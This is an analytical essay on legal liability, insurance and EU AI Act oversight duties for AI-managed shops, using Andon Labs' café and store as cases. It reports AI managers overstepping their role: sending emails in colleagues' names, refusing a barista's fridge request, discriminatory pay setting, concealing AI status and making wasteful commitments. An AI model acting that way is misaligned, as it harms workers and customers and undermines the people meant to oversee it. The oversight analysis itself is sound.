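According to the law firm Reed Smith, one of the directive's main changes is that more parties can be liable. If several are liable for the same injury, the customer can claim the full SEK 12,000 from any of them, and they then divide the cost.

| Defendant | Why it might be liable | Its best defence |
|---|---|---|
| The café | It made the sandwich | The sandwich was safe when the customer bought it |
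| The chicken supplier | It made a defective ingredient | The chicken was safe on delivery |
| The agent builder | It made the software that chose the cold plate | The software gave bad advice but was not a defective product |
| The model provider | It made a component of that software | The agent builder's design caused the defect |

The supplier is liable because the draft treats an ingredient as a component of the finished product. A Swedish shop that only resells food is less exposed to liability than a café that prepares it. If a tin of seafood made a customer ill, the shop could avoid product liability by naming a liable company in the European Economic Area within a month. In California, a retailer is strictly liable for a defective product, so Andon Market could not avoid liability by naming the cannery.

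Claims against the agent builder are much less certain. Under the new rules, both the developer of software and a company that puts its own name on it count as manufacturers. A café chain that sold its AI manager to other cafés under its own brand would therefore be liable as its manufacturer. But the directive's preamble excludes mere information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes.

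An agent builder could compare Mona's purchase of the cold plate, or an incorrect allergen list, with the newspaper column. The comparison is imperfect because a columnist wrote the advice, while the AI manager's text is the output of a program, which the directive treats as a product. The builder can also argue that the baristas should have noticed the cold plate was warm. A customer would have a stronger case if the AI manager had itself set a connected fridge to 14°C, because the software would then have spoiled the food without human involvement.

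The builder would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the failures that Andon Labs has publicised. The safety that people can reasonably expect also depends partly on what the builder says the software can do, so advertising an agent as able to run a whole café raises that expectation.

The model provider can argue that its component became dangerous only because of how the agent builder used it. This is a good defence if the error came from poor memory tools or missing limits, but a weaker one if the model made up a storage temperature when the correct one was in the manual it had been given. Changing models makes the evidence harder to assemble, so the café should record which version made each decision.

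The customer must sue within three years of when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and a company that might be liable. Her claim also normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or up to 25 years after if the injury is slow to appear.

### An injury with no careless employee

Someone injured by the café can't rely on product liability unless a defective product caused the injury. Mona once booked a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday with nowhere to leave the boxes. Suppose the driver follows an instruction in the booking to put them on the pavement, and a passer-by trips over them in the dark and breaks a wrist. The passer-by has to show that someone was careless.

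The passer-by could sue the driver or the haulage company. A claim against the café is harder because the Tort Liability Act covers careless employees but not software, and the baristas were asleep and knew nothing about the delivery.

The passer-by would therefore argue that the café itself was careless in how it organised its work. Swedish law makes this a little easier, because a claimant doesn't have to identify which person at a company was careless. Small failures by several people can also add up to carelessness, even if none of them was careless alone. For example, one founder might have known that Mona booked deliveries at odd hours, while another had removed a check on outgoing orders.

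Karakaya told Daily Sabah that AI can harm people if a company lacks "the required organizational infrastructure" and overlooks its mistakes. A court would look for similar failings by asking how likely an injury was, how serious it could be and how much it would have cost to prevent. Limiting deliveries to opening hours costs almost nothing, so the passer-by would have a good case if Mona had made similar bookings before. If this was the first such booking, and the company had tested the system and reviewed its orders every day, the passer-by might get nothing from the café.

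### Treating software like an employee

An expert group appointed by the European Commission proposed in 2019 that a company using autonomous technology for a job that a human assistant would otherwise do should be liable for the technology as it would be for the assistant. The American scholar Anat Lior argued for a similar rule in 2020, comparing AI systems to agents whose principals pay for the harm they cause. Mihailis Diamantis, another American scholar, proposed in 2023 that a company should be liable for the algorithms it "employs", meaning those it controls and benefits from.

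An employer pays only if the employee did something wrong, so a court would have to decide when software has been careless. The expert group would judge software by the human standard at first and, once machines outperform people, by comparison with similar technology that the company could have been expected to use. A competent manager would not have left the boxes there, so the AI clearly fails the human standard. Allergen lists are harder to judge because people often get them wrong too. An AI manager could make fewer mistakes than a human and still injure someone whom better software would have protected.

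Another objection is that the café has little control over the software. It cannot retrain a model the way it can train a barista, and one flaw may cause the same accident in hundreds of shops. Gerhard Wagner, a German tort scholar, has argued on such grounds that liability for autonomous systems should fall mainly on manufacturers. They are best able to fix the flaw, and liability would give them a reason to do so.

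The injured passer-by doesn't know who built the software, and may not know that the café uses any. It seems fairer to let them claim from the café, which chose to replace its manager with software, and leave the café to recover the money from the builder. Swedish legislators could extend employers' liability to cover harm caused by software, as they already have for harm caused by some pupils.

In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw no prospect of agreement. The 2022 proposal would have eased the burden of proof in fault-based claims across the EU. If a claimant proved that a defendant had breached a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems.

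National fault rules therefore still decide claims that product liability doesn't cover, such as the passer-by's claim or a supplier's claim for purely financial loss. The withdrawn proposal would have helped the passer-by link a known failure to the accident. But it still required a human or a company to be at fault, so it wouldn't have helped if everyone at the café had been careful.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

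California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) deals with a narrower problem by banning the defence that an AI acted autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025. The law firm Baker Botts reports that some AI developers had tried that defence.

If Luna told a customer over the store's handset that a candle could safely burn overnight, and the candle set fire to a table, Andon Labs could not defend itself by arguing that Luna had made up the advice on its own. Anthropic could not use that defense either if the customer sued it as the model's developer.

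But the statute doesn't make either company liable. The customer still needs a legal basis, such as the general rule, cited by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, that people must pay for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. The new provision, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, still lets defendants present evidence about causation and foreseeability. The store could point out that the candle's label warned against leaving it unattended, and Anthropic could argue that it couldn't have foreseen what a shop's software would tell customers about candles.

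That last argument, "nobody could have predicted what the model would do", differs mainly in wording from the banned one, "the model did it by itself", and courts will have to decide which arguments the ban covers. The ban is likely to matter most to a company with no evidence beyond the AI's autonomy. Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology association TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Its practical effect may be smaller than either side expected.

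Sweden has no such statute and probably doesn't need one for the café's own sandwiches, because the café is strictly liable for them and the argument would do little to help it. Such a statute would be more useful in the passer-by's case, where the café's best defence is that no human did anything wrong.

### What the café can get back

After paying the poisoned customer SEK 12,000, the café can ask the others who are liable to contribute. Under the draft, they divide the cost reasonably among themselves. If the contaminated chicken and a cold plate that was too warm contributed equally to the poisoning, the supplier might repay SEK 6,000. The café could then ask the agent builder for some of the rest, but it would have to show that the software was defective. A court might also find that the café should bear that part itself because it ignored its barista's request for a proper fridge.

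The café's other losses fall outside the new Act because only individuals can claim under it. Individuals can recover for injury, damage to property not used solely for work, and loss of data kept purely for personal use. The operating company cannot use the Act to recover the price of 6,000 napkins. Other Swedish tort law rarely covers such purely financial loss, so the company has to rely on its contract with the agent builder.

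Such contracts usually limit what the builder pays, partly because model providers limit what they pay the builder. The standard business terms of Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 capped each company's liability at roughly what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, and excluded lost profits. Luna's model use cost $6,500 a month, which would put the cap at $78,000. Both companies promised to defend customers against certain copyright claims, but not injury claims. A café that licensed its AI manager would normally have no contract with the model provider, so it could not claim even the capped amount.

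Suppose the builder charges the café SEK 6,000 a month and caps its liability at a year's fees, SEK 72,000. If 40 customers each have a claim for SEK 12,000, the claims total SEK 480,000. Even if the builder was entirely to blame, the café would bear at least SEK 408,000, unless a court set the cap aside as unreasonable. A court would be more willing to do so if the builder had been grossly negligent.

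The cap does not bind the customers, because under the draft no contract term can reduce an injured person's rights. They could claim the whole SEK 480,000 from the builder if they proved that its software was defective, which would matter most if the café had gone bankrupt. A builder that had paid them might then demand the money from the café under an indemnity clause, in which the café promised to cover claims arising from its business. The builder would recover little this way if the café were already bankrupt, but the demand could ruin a café that was still solvent.

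### Insurance

An ordinary Swedish business insurance policy usually includes liability cover for personal injury and defective products. An injured customer normally claims from the café, and the insurer pays the café's share above the excess. If the café is bankrupt, the Insurance Contracts Act of 2005 lets her claim directly from its insurer. When a café is almost out of money, as Mona's was in June, the policy could be worth more to the customer than the right to sue.

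Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses for use from January 2026 that remove cover for injury and damage arising out of generative AI. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, has drafted a much broader exclusion for policies such as directors' liability insurance. These clauses don't automatically apply in Sweden, but a Swedish insurer could write its own.

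A phrase such as "arising out of" is easier to apply to a chatbot that gives bad advice than to a café where AI makes most decisions. An insurer could argue that the salmonella arose out of generative AI because Mona bought the cold plate. The café could answer that it arose out of contaminated chicken, as it might have in any café. A broad reading of the phrase would leave an AI-run shop almost uninsured, since nearly everything that happens there follows from something the AI ordered, scheduled or wrote.

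A Swedish business must also tell its insurer about facts that are obviously important to the risk, even if the insurer doesn't ask. If the business carelessly fails to do so, the insurer may reduce its payment. The café's use of AI to manage the kitchen is probably such a fact, so the owner should disclose it in writing and ask the insurer to confirm that the policy covers decisions made by AI.

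### When the shop owner is a customer of Andon Labs

Until September 2026, these disputes between an operating company and an agent builder were mostly hypothetical for Andon Labs' shops, because Andon Labs was both. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the company announced that month that it was opening its platform. Ledge.ai's *AIに事業運営を丸ごと任せる* (2026) reports that the platform is called Pion and is available as a research preview. Another business can now own the shop, employ its staff and sell its food while Andon Labs supplies the AI manager.

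Other agent builders own the businesses their agents run. Skyfall AI bought three businesses for its agent, Steve-001, to run (Stanciuc, 2026, *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*). If Steve-001 makes an expensive mistake, Skyfall AI has no outside agent builder to claim against.

The owner of a café run through Pion would have the same legal obligations to customers, staff and authorities as any other café owner. Whether the owner could recover any losses from Andon Labs, and how much, would depend on their contract, and companies usually promise little about a preview product.

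| The owner's loss | Chance of recovering it from the agent builder |
|---|---|
| 6,000 unwanted napkins | Poor, unless the contract promised an order limit and the software ignored it |
| A sanction fee for a missed notification | Poor, since the owner had the duty and could have checked |
| Compensation paid to a poisoned customer | Fair if defective software caused the injury, up to any cap |
| Lost sales after news of the poisoning | Poor, because contracts usually exclude lost profits |

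An owner with some bargaining power could ask for a separate, higher liability cap for personal injury and for proof that the builder has insurance to cover it. Specific promises would also help, because a term such as "The agent will not place an order above SEK 5,000 without approval" is easy to enforce, whereas the parties could dispute what a promise to run the café well requires of the software.

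Andon Labs' openness about its failures could also count against the owner in such a dispute. An owner who read about the napkins and the eggs before signing up would find it hard to argue that they expected better performance.

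## Human oversight and the EU AI Act

From 2 December 2027, the EU AI Act will require human oversight of some decisions about staff, regardless of any contract terms. Most of an AI manager's daily work will fall outside that requirement, but a café owner can use a contract to require, for example, that a human approve large orders before the AI places them.

### Which tasks are high-risk

The Act reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" AI systems. It has no separate category for AI agents, but Steptoe's *AI Agents* notes that the European Commission considers the definition of an AI system broad enough to cover them. Outside regulated products such as machinery and lifts, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The annex's eight areas include education, policing and credit scoring, but not running a shop.

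Point 4 of the list covers employment. As reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it includes systems intended to recruit or select people, make decisions affecting the terms of work or dismissal, allocate tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate workers. Between them, Luna and Mona have done most of these things.

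A system with a listed use is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, such as one that uses personal data to predict how reliable an employee will be. The table applies the rules to a café, partly by analogy with the examples in *Employment*, a European Commission guidance page for companies.

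| Task | Likely classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering bread | Not high-risk | Not a listed use |
| Tracking a late delivery | Not high-risk | Does not evaluate staff |
| Finding a time for a job interview | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |
| Ranking or rejecting applicants | High-risk | Selects people for work |
| Filling shifts by availability alone | Probably not high-risk | Ignores behaviour and personal traits |
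| Giving the best shifts to punctual staff | High-risk | Allocates work based on behaviour |
| Checking camera footage for staff using their phones | High-risk | Monitors workers |
| Recommending a dismissal | High-risk | Affects whether someone keeps their job |
| Writing an allergen list | Not high-risk | Not a listed use |

The Act's "high-risk" category is a poor guide to what is most dangerous in a café. It can include software that allocates shifts, although a bad allocation mostly costs someone money. A wrong allergen list could kill a customer, but the Act leaves the list, defensibly, to food law, which already makes the operating company responsible for it.

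Leaving the final decision to a human does not change the classification. Angene (2026) advises employers in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even when a person formally makes that decision. If the August dismissal had happened in Stockholm under these rules, Andon Labs' review of Luna's recommendation would not have taken Luna out of the high-risk category.

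The Act classifies whole systems, so an AI manager that both hires staff and orders bread is high-risk. Its builder might try to avoid this by giving the jobs to separate AI agents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) would treat linked agents as one system if they serve a high-risk purpose together. An agent that logs late arrivals and another that uses the log to recommend dismissals would count as one system. A bread-ordering agent that shares nothing with them could stay outside that system. The guidelines will not bind courts even in their final form, which the Commission planned to adopt by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

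### When a shop owner becomes a provider

The Act places most duties on the provider, which develops a system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Andon Labs is both provider and deployer at the Stockholm café. If an ordinary café licensed Mona, Andon Labs would be the provider and the café's operating company would be the deployer. Google or OpenAI would have separate duties as the developer of a general-purpose model, and would need a written agreement with Andon Labs specifying the information and technical help Andon Labs needs to comply.

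The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, document how it works, run a quality management system, assess whether the system complies with the Act and register it in an EU database. A small firm that only deploys the system has none of these duties, but it can become a provider in three ways.

A business that uses an AI system can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways. It can put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, as a café chain might if it renamed Mona and advertised it as the chain's own. It can substantially modify a high-risk system, or it can change the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, if a café licenses an AI agent built only to order stock and the owner tells it to interview baristas, the café becomes the provider of a high-risk recruitment system. The original builder must then help the café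 with documents and technical access, unless the builder had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

An owner who connects a general chatbot to the café's email and asks it to choose a new barista could end up in the same position. According to DLA Piper (2026), the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose by deciding what to do with it. In its draft, the European Commission gives more weight to what the seller has said. It would treat a system as intended for high-risk uses if the seller presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. A line in the terms of service forbidding recruitment would not help a seller whose advertisements show the agent hiring staff.

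The Commission's approach is fairer to small businesses. A company that markets an AI agent as able to run a whole shop should expect the shop to need employees, and it can document how the agent works far better than a café owner can.

Replacing the underlying model, as Andon Labs did when it moved Mona from Gemini to GPT 5.5, could be a substantial modification. It is one if the provider did not plan for the change in its original assessment and the change affects whether the system complies. A builder that expects to change models every few months can plan for it, but would need tests showing that the new model still treats applicants and staff acceptably, because models can differ in how they handle such decisions. When Andon Labs replayed the August dismissal with seven models, they did not all recommend the same thing.

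An AI manager's behaviour can also change without a new model, as its stored notes accumulate. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. It advises providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. For Mona, that inventory would include Slack messages, wholesale orders, job offers and police applications.

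### What the deployer must do

From December 2027, a café that uses a high-risk AI manager will have the deployer duties set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. It must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A barista whom the owner names as overseer would lack the necessary authority if they could not overrule the AI's rota.

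The café must tell its staff and their representatives about the system before using it at work. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is helping to decide whether to hire them. Luna sometimes disclosed that it was an AI only when an applicant asked, so that practice would have to change.

The café must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them. Staff may dispute their pay or dismissal after that, so the owner should decide which records to keep longer, within the limits of data protection law, and make sure the agent builder does not delete them.

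If the café has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, the café must stop using it and inform the provider and the authority. The café must also report serious incidents, including breaches of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. Luna reportedly set women's pay $2 an hour below that of a man doing the same job. If an AI manager in Stockholm did the same with a gap of SEK 20 an hour, a human who noticed should correct the pay, take the AI manager off pay decisions and report what happened.

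An AI manager is hard to switch off if nobody else can run the shop. The Act requires providers to build in a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. At Andon Market, the employee could not take payments while Luna was offline, so stopping Luna also stopped sales. A café needs to give its baristas a written fallback plan that lists who approves orders, pays wages and answers complaints while the AI manager is offline.

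The maximum fine for breaching these duties is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and the lower of the two applies to small companies. At April's rate, the café's sales would be about SEK 1.1 million a year, so a company with no other turnover would face a maximum fine of around SEK 33,000.

### What applies now and what comes later

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems used in employment were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation amending the Act, postponed them by 16 months. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

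| Applies from | Rule | Effect on an AI-run café |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI | The AI manager may not infer baristas' emotions from their voices or faces, except for medical or safety reasons |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models | Binds companies such as Google and OpenAI, not the café |
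| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties | The AI manager has to identify itself to people who deal with it directly |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for uses listed in Annex III | Covers hiring, monitoring and dismissal |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Rarely relevant to a café |

The Omnibus also softened companies' duty to make sure their staff understand AI. They no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge, but must still take measures to support it. In a café, this could be as simple as telling new baristas that the AI manager forgets earlier orders and showing them whom to call when it does.

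Mona itself may be exempt from the high-risk duties for a while. These duties apply to a system already in service on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. A new model might well count as such a change, and Andon Labs replaced Mona's model within months of opening the café. The rule creates an odd incentive, because the exemption would last longest for an owner who never updated the AI manager.

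Andon Labs might also claim the Act's exemption for systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. This seems unlikely to succeed because the café sells coffee to the public and employs people, and the company now offers its platform to other businesses. A separate exemption for testing before a system reaches the market does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

Swedish workers could get better protection before December 2027, because the Act lets member states adopt rules more favourable to workers and lets employers and unions agree on such rules in collective agreements. For example, the restaurant union HRF could demand that a named human approve every dismissal.

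### Supervision in Sweden

The AI Act applies directly in Sweden, but the country has to decide which authorities enforce it and what powers they have. In October 2025, a government inquiry proposed a supplementary Swedish Act under which the Post and Telecom Authority (PTS) would coordinate supervision and other authorities, including the privacy authority IMY, would supervise particular areas. The final law may divide the work differently, so an owner should ask PTS which authority will supervise AI that manages staff.

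Other laws already give Swedish authorities much of the power they would need. IMY can investigate how an AI manager uses applicants' data, Arbetsmiljöverket can inspect the risks of being managed by software, and the Equality Ombudsman can pursue discrimination. The AI Act's rules on managing workers do not yet apply, so an employee unhappy with an AI manager should go to one of these authorities or a union.

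### Why people miss an AI's mistakes

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick demonstrated this bias in 1999 with a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only the instruments. When the aid failed to alert participants to events, they missed more of them than the group without it did. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it.

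The management researcher Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found a similar effect in recruitment. For a 2022 paper, he had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with AI assistance of varying quality. Recruiters with the better AI judged applications less accurately than those with the worse one, apparently because they made less effort. If this holds for AI managers, each improvement in the model weakens the human check and makes the remaining mistakes harder to catch.

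The same year, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect of them. He worried that oversight rules make flawed systems look acceptable, and wanted institutions to show that their oversight works before relying on it. A café could test its reviewer by slipping a few wrong orders into the approval queue each month and counting how many the reviewer catches.

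The August dismissal illustrates the opposite problem, in which reviewers steer the agent instead of simply deferring to it. Prompts from Andon Labs' reviewers led Luna from recommending a verbal warning to recommending the dismissal, which they then approved. They may well have been right about the employee, but Luna's recommendation was no longer an independent opinion that could confirm their own.

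It is easy to steer a language model in this way, because a leading question can change its answer and the model will usually give reasons for the new one. Article 14 mentions the risk that people rely too much on an AI system, but not the risk that they steer it towards an answer. The OECD's *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store*, an AI-written entry in its incident database, mentions human intervention in the final decision but not the prompting that came before it.

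An employer can reduce both problems. The reviewer should read the attendance record and write down a provisional view before seeing the AI manager's recommendation, which makes it harder to defer without thinking. The employer should save the reviewer's prompts as well as the AI's answers, so that an employee, union or court can see who first suggested dismissal. It could also give the model the same facts again with a neutral question, to check whether the original wording affected the recommendation.

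### Four ways to supervise a shop

No single method of oversight would have caught all the failures at the two shops.

| Method | Cost | Would probably have caught | Would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval before an act | From ten minutes to over an hour a day | The invented street sketch, the emails in colleagues' names, the 5 a.m. delivery | Bread that the AI manager forgot to order |
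| Spending limit | Almost nothing | The three-year electricity contract, if the limit counts the total commitment | Cheap purchases such as napkins and eggs |
| Review after the fact | An hour or two a week | Repeated missed bread deadlines, unrecorded late arrivals | The first mistake of any kind |
| Named responsible person | Some paid time every day | The payment that staff could not take while Luna was offline | Problems that nobody reports |

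Having a human approve every decision in advance would be relatively inexpensive. If an AI manager makes 40 decisions a day and a human spends two minutes on each, the reviews take 40 hours in a 30-day month. At the San Francisco store's hourly wage of $24, that costs $960, compared with the $6,500 a month the store spent on AI models. Keeping the reviewer attentive is harder, because by the thirtieth routine order they are probably clicking "approve" without reading.

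A human could check only applications to authorities, contracts longer than a month, deliveries outside opening hours and decisions about someone's job, whereas Willison wanted a check on every outgoing action that affects others. If that left five approvals a day, the work would take ten minutes, and the reviewer would have time to look properly at the street sketch. The reviewer also has to know the shop. Any of the café's baristas would have remembered that it had no stove, but someone in San Francisco might have approved its order for 120 eggs.

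Spending limits work without anyone's attention, but they restrict only the amount spent. Mona's 6,000 napkins may have cost less than a week's bread, so a limit on quantity would have been more useful. Under the electricity contract, at the invented figures used earlier (20,000 kilowatt-hours a year at SEK 0.80 each), the café would pay about SEK 1,300 a month, well within a SEK 5,000 limit, but SEK 48,000 over three years. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole commitment, which the payment card alone cannot check.

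Reviewing decisions afterwards is the best way to find what the AI manager failed to do. Nobody can approve or reject a bread order that was never placed, but a weekly list of missing menu items would have revealed the pattern. Such a review comes too late for the first poisoned customer or a worker already dismissed, so it suits mistakes that are easy to reverse. Simple alarms can catch some omissions sooner, such as a message to a barista's phone if no bread order has gone out an hour before the bakery's deadline.

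A named responsible person catches problems mainly because staff know whom to call. When Mona refused the barista a proper fridge for the sandwiches, a human with a small budget could have overruled it the same day. Naming someone also makes it clearer to a prosecutor who had the duty to check, which gives the named person a strong reason to check and to ask for enough time to do so.

Kolt doubts that monitoring can keep up with AI agents that act very quickly and make decisions nobody can interpret. This objection is serious for a company running hundreds of shops, but much less so for one café with fewer than ten purchases on most days. A person could read all of Mona's outgoing emails in one short sitting, but the café's problem was that nobody was required to read them.

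### Proposals for new rules

Some proposals aim to let outsiders identify who operates an AI agent. Alan Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that agents carry identifiers and that companies keep logs of the agents' activity. A bakery that received an order from Mona could then look up the operating company before filling it. This would solve a problem at the café, where sources disagree about which company is in charge.

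Blycha and colleagues propose a more ambitious system, in which an independent registry ties every AI agent to one or more identified legal persons. Software would check each act against the agent's legal authority as it happened, and the responsible person could revoke that authority at once. They argue that existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether anyone validly authorised the act. The proposed system has not yet been tested empirically, which they list among the open questions.

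Most of those measures seem unnecessary for a café. Sweden already registers companies and their directors, so all that is missing is a reliable link from the AI manager's email address to the company. Requiring every message from an AI manager to include the company's registration number and a human contact would provide most of the benefit at almost no cost. Dishonest companies could give false details, but they could also get around the fuller measures by registering a front man as the responsible human.

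Better records would help the public as well as the courts. Much of what outsiders know about the two shops comes from journalists and Andon Labs. The OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns*, another AI-written database entry, reports that no direct harm has occurred but classifies the café as an incident because of harm to an employee's well-being. A duty to give logs to an inspector or an injured person would produce better evidence, but publishing the logs in full would expose the staff's private messages.

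Compulsory insurance would address a different gap by compensating people when the company that harmed them has no money. In October 2020 the European Parliament recommended it for high-risk AI, together with strict liability. Sweden already requires car insurance, so a person hit by a car is compensated even if the driver can't pay. A customer poisoned by a bankrupt café has a similar need. But insurers have little data on AI-run shops, and some exclude all AI-related claims. If the law required cover that nobody would sell at a reasonable price, it would in effect ban AI managers from small businesses. Legislators could start by forbidding insurers to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary cover for customers' injuries.

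Governments have also begun to publish voluntary frameworks for AI agents. Singapore's, issued in January 2026, recommends limiting an agent's tools and access in advance and deciding when a human must approve its actions. The US standards institute NIST began work on standards for AI agents the following month. Neither creates rights for a customer or a barista, but both could matter in court, because a company that ignored widely published precautions would find it harder to show that it had been careful.

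### The case against new rules

Desai and Riedl think existing law and software controls can meet society's demands if developers keep improving how they align AI agents with users' interests. They want agents to explain themselves so that users can prevent mistakes as well as correct them. An AI manager might write, "I am ordering 6,000 napkins because the last box is empty," and wait for a reply. A human would spot the error at once, even if the explanation did not fully reflect how the model reached its decision.

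The argument that existing law is enough is strong for most of what a café does. The operating company must already sell safe food, pay its suppliers and taxes, and give its staff legally required rest, whether a human or software makes the decisions. Another statute repeating these duties for AI would add paperwork but no protection. A small café also has less time for paperwork than a supermarket chain with its own lawyers.

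It is weaker for decisions about workers. A rejected applicant may not know that software made the choice, and an employee cannot challenge a record of late arrivals if nobody kept it. The AI Act's duties to inform people, keep logs and appoint a competent overseer address these problems. For a café that licenses its AI manager, these duties require a notice, some storage space and a few hours of a trained person's time each month.

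Small firms face a much heavier burden if they count as providers. An owner who sets up a homemade AI manager and lets it choose a barista could face documentation and quality rules written with software companies in mind. The Act lets small firms submit technical documentation on a simplified form, but this helps only a little. The owner can avoid these rules more easily by choosing the barista personally and having the AI manager order the bread instead.
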